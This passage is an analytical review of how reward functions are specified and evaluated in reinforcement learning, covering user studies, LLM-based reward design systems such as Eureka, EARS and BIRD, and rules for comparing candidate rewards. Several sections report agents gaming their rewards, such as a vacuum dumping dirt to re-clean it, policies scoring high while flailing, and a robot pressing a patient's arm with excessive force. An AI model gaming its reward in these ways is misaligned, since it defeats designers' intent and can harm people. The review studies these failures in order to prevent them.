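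To specify a goal, participants chose which of six or seven listed facts should be true at the end. To specify a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking each action while each fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Each of the 15 participants wrote a goal and a reward for every task, producing 45 goals and 45 rewards.

Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier to get right than rewards, but only 18% of goals were correct, compared with 47% of rewards. The most common mistake was to include facts that were true only along the way. For example, if the robot has to put the suitcase down at the end, a goal that includes "the robot is holding the suitcase" can't be achieved. Participants were describing the steps instead of the result, which is less of a problem for rewards because a table of rewards can include steps.

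Two smaller variants tested this explanation. In one, five people saw videos that highlighted when a fact became false. In the other, 15 people worked only on the suitcase task and gave points for facts alone, not for combinations of facts and actions.

| Study | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|
| Main study (45 of each) | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that become false (15 of each) | 73% | 67% |
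| Suitcase task, points for facts alone (15 of each) | 67% | 67% |

In the first variant, the results for goals and rewards differ by a single answer. Rani and colleagues conclude from the second variant that including actions helped people write rewards. The data hardly support this, since the share of correct rewards was higher without actions. The suitcase task may simply have been easier than the other two.

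In the main study, writing a goal took 82 seconds on average and writing a reward took 149. Participants rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and 13 of the 15 found goals easier. They rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. If higher numbers mean greater success, as seems likely from their other answers, people felt more successful with goals even though they made more mistakes with them. A designer who relied on users' confidence would therefore choose the wrong format for this task.

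The people who predicted behaviour chose the right video out of three 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Time and mental demand did not differ significantly, but most preferred goals.

### Underspecification and overspecification

Rani and colleagues call a specification underspecified if an unintended behaviour is also optimal under it. It is overspecified if it picks out the intended behaviour but a smaller specification would too. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward is the number of nonzero entries.

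Suppose a robot should take a suitcase to room B and then return to its dock. The goal "suitcase in B" is underspecified, because the robot can stop in B. "Suitcase in B and robot at the dock" is exactly enough. Adding "the robot's hand is empty" overspecifies the goal if the robot has to let go of the suitcase to leave it in B.

Underspecification can produce surprising behaviour, while overspecification can rule out good solutions that the designer didn't think of. But an underspecified goal does no harm if the designer doesn't care about what it leaves open, such as which of two equally short corridors a robot takes.

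Rani and colleagues expected people to leave things out more often than add too much, but found the opposite. Of the 21 correct rewards, 16 were overspecified and four underspecified. Six of the eight correct goals were overspecified.

The comparison is less even than it looks, because the four underspecified rewards counted as correct although they allowed other behaviour, whereas a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong. Without those four rewards, the share of correct rewards falls from 47% to 38%. By the paper's formal definition, even a reward of zero everywhere is correct, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

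Discounting can also stop a reward from matching its goal. Rani and colleagues state that a correct goal becomes a correct reward if the agent gets equal points for each of the goal's facts that holds on exit. Suppose one of two facts already holds and the other takes seven steps to achieve. With 1 point per fact and γ = 0.9, leaving at once earns 1, while achieving the second fact first earns 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, so the agent leaves with half the goal unmet.

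With only 15 people writing specifications, the main result could easily depend on the interface, as the first variant suggests. The tests for time and workload also treat each person's three answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The tasks involved no chance and agents couldn't get stuck in loops, but chance and repeated rewards caused many of the experts' errors on the Hungry-Thirsty grid. Participants received a complete list of measurable facts, which real designers have to work out for themselves.

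### What language models take over

Eureka, the 2023 system in which GPT-4 writes reward functions, replaced much of the knowledge a designer would need about how to accomplish the task and how the agent learns. Ma and colleagues still had to supply a task description, the environment's code and a function that scores the trained agent. They decided what counts as success when they chose that scoring function, and Eureka automated the search for a reward to achieve it.

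Much of Eureka's information about the algorithm came from training. When Ma and colleagues withheld the record of how each reward term had changed during training, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. On tasks they selected for another test, Eureka did better when it started from a reward written by a person, even a poor one. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

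In another experiment, written comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run replaced the scoring function. The resulting agent ran a little more slowly, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

Newer systems also leave this judgement to a model. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained with systems like Eureka often reach the final goal but follow the instructions poorly. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) give the example in *ROOT* of a four-legged robot that should trot but pushes itself along with its front legs and drags the others. A trot is easier to recognise than to define in code, so their system needs only a sentence from the user and uses a model that can interpret video to criticise each trained robot.

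People modestly preferred ROOT's robots, choosing them in 51% to 63% of comparisons. The video model's ratings can also differ from direct measurements. For an ant-like robot that should crawl sideways like a crab, the video ratings were 4.4 out of 5 for ROOT and 2.7 for an older method, but a measure based on when the feet touched the ground gave 48% for ROOT and 65% for the older method.

### Learning a reward from imagined outcomes

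Eureka and ROOT both train many agents, which is impractical if each trial is slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that produces a reward without running anything in the environment. It takes a short description of the task, code describing what the agent can observe and, optionally, a statement of what people want.

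In the first stage, two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list possible objectives, discard those that the available observations can't measure, and write a small program to measure each of the rest. For pandemic policy, the resulting features might be the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also guess the range of totals each feature could reach over an episode.

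In the second stage, EARS draws totals at random from these ranges to create imagined trajectories. The labeller then chooses the better of two, for example fewer critical cases with a long lockdown or more cases with looser rules. The two differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. From these choices, EARS learns a weight for each feature. If the labeller would accept ten more days of strict lockdown to avoid one more unit of critical illness, the weight on illness must be more than ten times the weight on a day of lockdown. The version of EARS that assumes error-free answers searches for pairs that could still be ranked either way by weights that fit all earlier answers.

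Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on Pan and colleagues' simulators for pandemic policy, insulin treatment and traffic, with two true rewards for each. They compared it with asking a language model to write the reward directly. They gave both methods either a realistic description, like one a careful person might write, or a privileged one based on the true reward's code. For EARS, a language model read the description and answered the comparisons. The table gives the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient with the true reward, where 1 is perfect agreement.

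| True reward | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, privileged | EARS, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost and risk | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distance | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
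| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A description sometimes helped direct prompting a lot, but more detail did not always produce a better reward, even when the detail was accurate. A realistic description raised the coefficient from −0.20 to 0.79 for the insulin reward based on cost and risk, but lowered it from −0.08 to −0.37 for the pandemic reward with a political cost.

EARS succeeded most clearly on the health-based insulin reward. It failed on the pandemic reward with a political cost when given only the realistic description. It did badly with either description on the traffic reward that includes safe distances.

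The pandemic failure probably has to do with the size of one penalty. The true reward subtracts up to 10 for tightening the rules while infections are very low, but only 0.1 for each step at the strictest level. One premature tightening can therefore reduce the reward as much as 100 steps at the strictest level, in an episode of 192 steps. The realistic description says only that the agent should be "very hesitant" to tighten prematurely. The privileged description gives the relative size of the two penalties, and EARS reached 0.32 with it.

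EARS reached 0.73 on the same task when it was given 2,000 somewhat noisy answers based on the true reward instead of a description. This suggests the features were adequate and the weights were the problem. However, the comparison favours EARS because of how the answers were produced. To answer questions about imagined trajectories, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to translate the true reward into EARS's features, and they fitted this translation to the same 500 trajectories they used for the final score.

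Choosing the features was just as important. The agent in the pandemic simulator observes 312 numbers. Without its first stage, EARS compared trajectories on these raw observations, and the coefficient fell from 0.73 to −0.42.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train agents on the learned rewards, so the study measures agreement with the true reward but not how well an agent learns. They also used no human labellers, so it is still unknown whether people can sensibly compare imagined trajectories, some of which are physically impossible.

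### Whether requiring less knowledge is always better

In *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, Zhao and Campos (2021) present a near-natural language for specifying goals, with commands such as "reach", "avoid" and "minimize". They argue that users should only have to know what they want, not how to make the agent achieve it. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a person would describe the desired behaviour in ordinary words and a language model would fill in the rest from its knowledge of physics, social norms and human preferences.

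There is a good case for letting designers specify the outcome they want without specifying how to achieve it. The people who know what outcome they want, such as doctors or patients, often know nothing about learning algorithms. Designers can also be wrong about the means, as with the bicycle that rode in circles, and they avoid that mistake if they don't have to specify the means.

If the designer leaves knowledge out of the specification, the agent has to get it elsewhere, for example through exploration, which can be very slow. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. The agents succeeded 2.3% of the time when rewarded only for reaching the goal, and 97.6% of the time with a reward that a language model had written and revised.

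A language model that writes a reward function may make assumptions that don't fit the environment. Wang and colleagues found that models' first attempts often gave too much reward for intermediate steps or misread the environment's code. On a small grid with lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without any extra reward and 38% of the time with the reward from the model's first attempt. When the researchers gave the models a full description of the environment and warnings about common mistakes from the start, later rounds of feedback made no statistically reliable difference in any of six comparisons. A person who can write that description may therefore save several rounds of training.

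The remaining source is labels, which can make up for a bad guess about means. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, robots started with the exact opposite of a sensible guess and still learned to succeed every time, because the comparisons corrected it. But the comparisons had to be mostly right. On the button-press task, with a sensible guess based on distances, robots succeeded 99% of the time when 10% of the comparisons were wrong, and only 46% of the time when 15% were wrong.

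## Comparing specifications on several criteria at once

Few rewards are best on intent, speed, robustness and labour at once, so a designer who has measured several candidates still has to choose among them. Researchers disagree about whether to judge a reward first by what it states or by how the trained agent behaves.

### State what you want, not how to get it

Sutton and Barto give the first view as a rule in their textbook. They write, in a sentence that Booth and colleagues quote, that the reward tells the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Russell and Norvig give almost the same advice in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. Their example is a vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up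 again. If it instead gets a point for every clean square at every time step, dumping dirt only lowers its score.

The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. An agent that learns well does whatever raises its return.
2. Designers' ideas about how to accomplish a task are sometimes wrong, or right only in some situations.
3. If a reward favours a method, a capable agent will use that method even where it defeats the purpose.
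4. Designers can pass on what they know about methods in other ways.

The bicycle that rode in circles illustrates the first three. For the fourth, according to Knox and colleagues, Sutton and Barto suggest putting such knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value estimates. The agent can then correct that knowledge through experience, but it cannot correct its reward.

### Judge a reward by the agent it produces

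The opposing view is the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues. It also has four premises:

1. Designers care how the agent behaves, not how much reward it collects.
2. Every real agent has limits, such as a short training time, little memory or a poor model of its environment.
3. An agent with such limits may do better on the true task metric if it learns from some other reward.
4. The metric can itself be one of the candidate rewards, so choosing the candidate with the best results can't do worse than using the metric, apart from errors in measuring the results.

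The optimal reward is then

r* = argmax over r in R_A of E[F(h(A, r, M))].

A is the agent, R_A is the set of rewards it could learn from, and M is an environment drawn at random from those the agent may face. The history h records everything that happens while A learns from r in M, and F scores h on the true task metric. F counts the mistakes the agent makes while learning, so a reward that speeds up learning scores higher, whereas Eureka's version of the formula scores only the trained policy. Averaging over environments favours rewards that work in many of them. The formula does not account for the effort of finding r*.

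In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested the idea on a simulated bird that eats worms. The bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird notices a worm only when both are in the same cell, and it does not remember which corridors it has searched. The true metric is the number of worms eaten.

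The candidate rewards had the form

r(s, a) = β₁ · eaten + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where "eaten" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The second term rewards the bird for doing things it has not done recently. Setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 gives the metric itself. The best weights in the search were 0.147 and 0.989.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
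|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Learns from the metric | 0.09 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 745 |
| Also remembers where it has searched | 1,153 |

The bird that learned from the metric ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. The next worm was always somewhere else, but the bird probably kept returning to where it found its first one, because its model linked no other place with food.

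In another version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It needed to plan eight steps ahead to reach a worm from the farthest cell, and when it could plan that far or farther, no reward did better than the metric. With fewer steps, the best reward sometimes helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from the metric.

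A second experiment by Singh and colleagues goes further against the rule, because the best reward function rewarded a method before it was useful. An agent could get food only by opening a box and eating at once, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave the agent a small reward for opening boxes, even empty ones. When food appeared, this agent was ready to eat it, while agents rewarded only according to their hunger still had to learn that boxes contain food.

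### What each side can reply

A defender of the rule can answer that these rewards suit only the agents they were chosen for. The bird's best reward gives 0.147 for eating a worm, so even the best agent in the table would gain only 0.017 per step from eating. Waiting 20 steps instead of 10 before repeating an action adds 0.989 × (1/10 − 1/20) = 0.049 per step, almost three times as much. An agent that could fully maximise this reward would probably look for variety instead of worms. Knox and colleagues warn of the same danger with shaping, which can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who sees the faster learning may never notice this loss.

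Supporters of the framework can reply that the designer should search again whenever the agent changes. There is also some evidence that good rewards carry over to new environments. Sorg and colleagues found one reward for a grid with a dark room, where the bird couldn't tell two cells apart, and another for a grid with a strong fan. On the fan grid, the dark-room reward led to 782 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 806 for that grid's own best reward and 335 when the metric itself was the reward. But both grids used the same kind of agent, so these results don't show whether a reward carries over to stronger agents.

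Repeating the search takes a lot of computation. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) call finding the optimal reward a big challenge and note that the original exhaustive search does not scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjust the reward gradually while the agent learns.

The fourth premise of the rule is also questionable. The influence of initial value estimates fades as the agent learns, but the bird has to keep exploring for as long as it lives. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto themselves depart from their rule for this reason. To make an agent called Dyna-Q+ explore, they add a bonus much like the bird's to its reward. The bonus is κ√τ, where κ is a constant and τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action.

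The Hungry-Thirsty grid supports both sides. The best rewards penalised thirst in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where the agent has one long life, but the best one for Q-learning with γ = 0.99 in Booth and colleagues' short episodes ignored it. Here a search that looked only at results picked a reward that states only the goal. (The two searches also tried different values, so the length of the agent's life may not be the only reason they disagree.)

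### Keeping the true reward and the shaping separate

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Russell and Norvig's advice is about the measure used to judge the agent, and the optimal reward framework also has such a measure, F. The disagreement is about whether the agent must also learn from this measure.

Knox and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the designer writes the true reward and the shaping as two separate functions, trains the agent on their sum, and reports both the true return and the shaped return. In Klassen's four-state version of the bicycle task, an agent that makes 107 round trips between the first two states has a shaped return of +107 and a true return of −214, so a designer who saw only the shaped return would think training was going well.

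The compromise works only if somebody can write down the true reward. It reveals harmful shaping but does not prevent it. Potential-based shaping would prevent the harm, but the bird's bonus is not potential-based because it depends on the bird's earlier actions as well as its state.

### Six methods with equal training budgets

Programs that search for rewards automatically put the second view into practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, released in October 2026, presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs many such programs in one framework. Most of them repeat the same five steps:

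1. A language model writes candidate rewards from a description of the task and information about the environment.
2. Automatic checks discard candidates that don't run, and sometimes candidates that look unpromising.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
4. A benchmark score, or a model that watches video of the policy, rates the result.
5. The program keeps the best candidate or candidates, and the language model revises them using the feedback.

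The third step takes most of the computation, but reading the code isn't enough to tell which rewards are good. In one round of Eureka on the button-press task, all eight candidates passed the checks. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced a policy that never succeeded.

The study compared six published methods.

| Method | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Eureka | keeps the candidate with the best score and revises it |
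| REvolve | breeds new rewards within several separate populations |
| R* | also swaps parts between rewards and refits their numbers |
| RF-Agent | explores a tree of earlier rewards, including weak ones that might lead somewhere |
| CARD | writes one reward per round and skips training if it ranks past failures above past successes |
| RDA | rates policies from video and never sees the benchmark score |

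The same language model wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, while CARD trained four. Within each group of tasks, all methods used the same learning algorithm. The 21 tasks came from Meta-World, the MuJoCo locomotion and control tasks, HumanoidBench and Assistax, which simulates a robot arm caring for a patient.

REvolve did best on every group except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. None of the other methods was consistently better than another. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect with a tenth of the training. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the language model mostly adjusted a reward's weights instead of changing its structure.

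These results differ from what the methods' own papers suggest. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tree search beat earlier methods on 17 other tasks, but the search had no consistent advantage here. Part of the reason may be that BIRD gave every method an equal budget, which can make a method designed for a long search look weak. To equalize the budgets, BIRD halved the number of candidates per round for Eureka, REvolve and R*, cut RF-Agent from eleven rounds to five, and doubled RDA's candidates.

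The study then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, in up to three methods on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the language model a history of four turns

Most of the other choices had small or uncertain effects, including putting advice on reward design in the prompt and breaking the task into subtasks. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still look helpful by chance at the usual 95% level, so one of the four apparent benefits may not be real.

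The researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and found five simple additions to RDA that together improved it. The improved method came second of eight overall, behind a variant that ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of by video. Both kept their places after the researchers removed every task used during development.

### High scores for behaviour that people reject

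All of these searches depend on F, the score that decides which reward is best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked the benchmarks' scores by having two of its authors rate 257 video clips for how fully the agent completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked. The raters didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was about, and two people can't represent people in general.

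| Tasks | Clips | Correlation between completion rating and benchmark score | Average score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The figure for Assistax is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.76.

The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax the raters were too generous, because a video often doesn't show whether the tool is touching the patient. On HumanoidBench the scores were too high. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The walking and crawling policies flailed. A designer therefore can't tell from a low correlation whether to distrust the score or the raters.

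A second measure can reveal problems that the first one misses. The itch-scratching policy that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons scored well on Assistax's main reward but badly on a second one based on human preferences. Lee and colleagues measure success separately from whether the policy follows the instruction. In one of their tasks, a humanoid should push a package gently to a target. A policy trained with Eureka threw the package there, which counts as a success but not as following the instruction.

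Naturalness is harder to measure than completion. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Replacing people with a model doesn't remove the difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the study's video-rating model differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on high-scoring policies, while the human raters differed by about 0.23. A search that relies on such a model gets its least reliable feedback when its policies are already good.

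### Three rules for combining criteria

A designer who has several measurements of each reward needs a rule for choosing among the rewards. Suppose four candidate rewards for a self-driving car are scored from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The speed score falls evenly from 10 for the fastest candidate to 0 for the slowest.

| Reward | Match with intent | Speed (hours of training) | Robustness | Ease of design | Average |
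|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 (40) | 7 | 9 | 6.5 |
| B | 10 | 5 (22) | 5 | 5 | 6.3 |
| C | 6 | 10 (4) | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| D | 6 | 7.5 (13) | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |

One rule is to reject every reward that fails on intent and rank the rest. If C and D rank a crash above a parked car, the designer rejects both. If speed is the most important remaining criterion, the designer chooses B.

A weighted score multiplies a reward's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results. With equal weights, C scores highest, although it is one of the rewards that the first rule rejects. A scores higher than C when intent has more than 40% of the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally. B never scores highest, because A has a higher total on those three criteria.

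The third rule keeps every undominated reward. One reward dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. C dominates D, so the rule removes D and keeps A, B and C. This rule needs no weights, but it often leaves the designer with a long list. If scores on the four criteria were independent, a given reward would beat another on all four only one time in 16.

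Adding a useless candidate can also change which reward wins under weighted scoring. Suppose someone adds a fifth reward that takes 400 hours to train and does badly on every other criterion. The speed scale now runs from 4 to 400 hours, so A's speed score rises from 0 to 9.1 and its average rises to 8.8. C's average stays at 7.5, so A now wins, although neither reward has changed. Fixing the scale in advance avoids this, but the designer then has to decide how much an hour of training is worth.

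Raising the weight on intent does not turn a weighted score into the first rule, because at any weight below 100%, a large enough advantage on other criteria can make up for a small enough failure on intent. Designers who want a reward to give safety absolute priority face the same problem, as the continuity axiom implies.

The first rule is the best place to start, because learning the wrong task quickly is no advantage. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on the test for intent. A sensible test checks whether the best policy is the intended one and whether the reward matches the comparisons on which people agree. A stricter test that required the reward to rank all policies correctly would reject almost everything, as Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable rewards implies. Even the looser test can reject nearly every candidate, as it did with the published driving rewards, and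 the designer then has to write a new one. Booth and colleagues also checked intent first in their experiments, removing rewards that obviously made endless drinking the best policy before ranking the remaining 5,196 by results.

### Three rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty grid

The next table applies the four criteria to the sparse reward, Singh and colleagues' dense reward, and the reward written by the expert whose agent drinks forever. "Not measured" means that neither Singh and colleagues nor Booth and colleagues report a result.

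| | Sparse [0, 0, 1, 1] | Dense [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] | Expert's [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: better policy with food nine steps away | fetch food | fetch food | drink forever |
| Intent: EPIC distance from the metric | 0 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Speed: Q-learning, one life of 75,000 steps | very poor | best of 3,240 | not measured |
| Speed: PPO and A2C, 5,000 episodes | best of 107 | not measured | not measured |
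| Robustness: other layouts | right on all of them | chosen for its average over random layouts | best policy depends on the distance |
| Robustness: other algorithms | not the best of 107 with DDQN or Q-learning | not measured | not measured |
| Knowledge needed | only hunger counts | thirst prevents eating, and how large the penalty should be | how good each condition is compared with the others |
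| Labour | not measured | a search through 3,240 rewards | part of a one-hour session |

The distances weight all locations and all four conditions equally. For the policy with food nine steps away, the dense reward gives about 0.10 per step for fetching food and −0.01 for drinking forever.

The first rule removes the expert's reward without any training. The other two rules are hard to apply because some cells are empty. Nobody has measured how fast agents learn from the expert's reward, so the designer can't tell whether the sparse reward dominates it, and a weighted score would need a guess for every empty cell. Testing intent first also saves work, because the designer can skip the other cells for a reward that fails.

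Neither of the two remaining rewards is better on every criterion. The sparse one matches the metric exactly, takes less knowledge to write, and is the safer choice for PPO or A2C. The dense one has the better record with Q-learning over a long lifetime without restarts. That record may make it look better than it is, because Singh and colleagues scored every reward at its best learning rate and exploration rate, which hides any sensitivity to those settings.

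They suspect that the sparse reward did badly because it contains no negative numbers, so initial estimates near zero don't encourage exploration as they do with a step penalty. A designer who uses Q-learning could therefore first try subtracting a small constant from the sparse reward. This leaves the task unchanged if episodes have a fixed length, and it requires no knowledge about thirst. In Singh and colleagues' long-life version, though, the best reward of this kind did worse than rewards that penalised thirst, so a designer in that setting would have reason to try the dense reward next.
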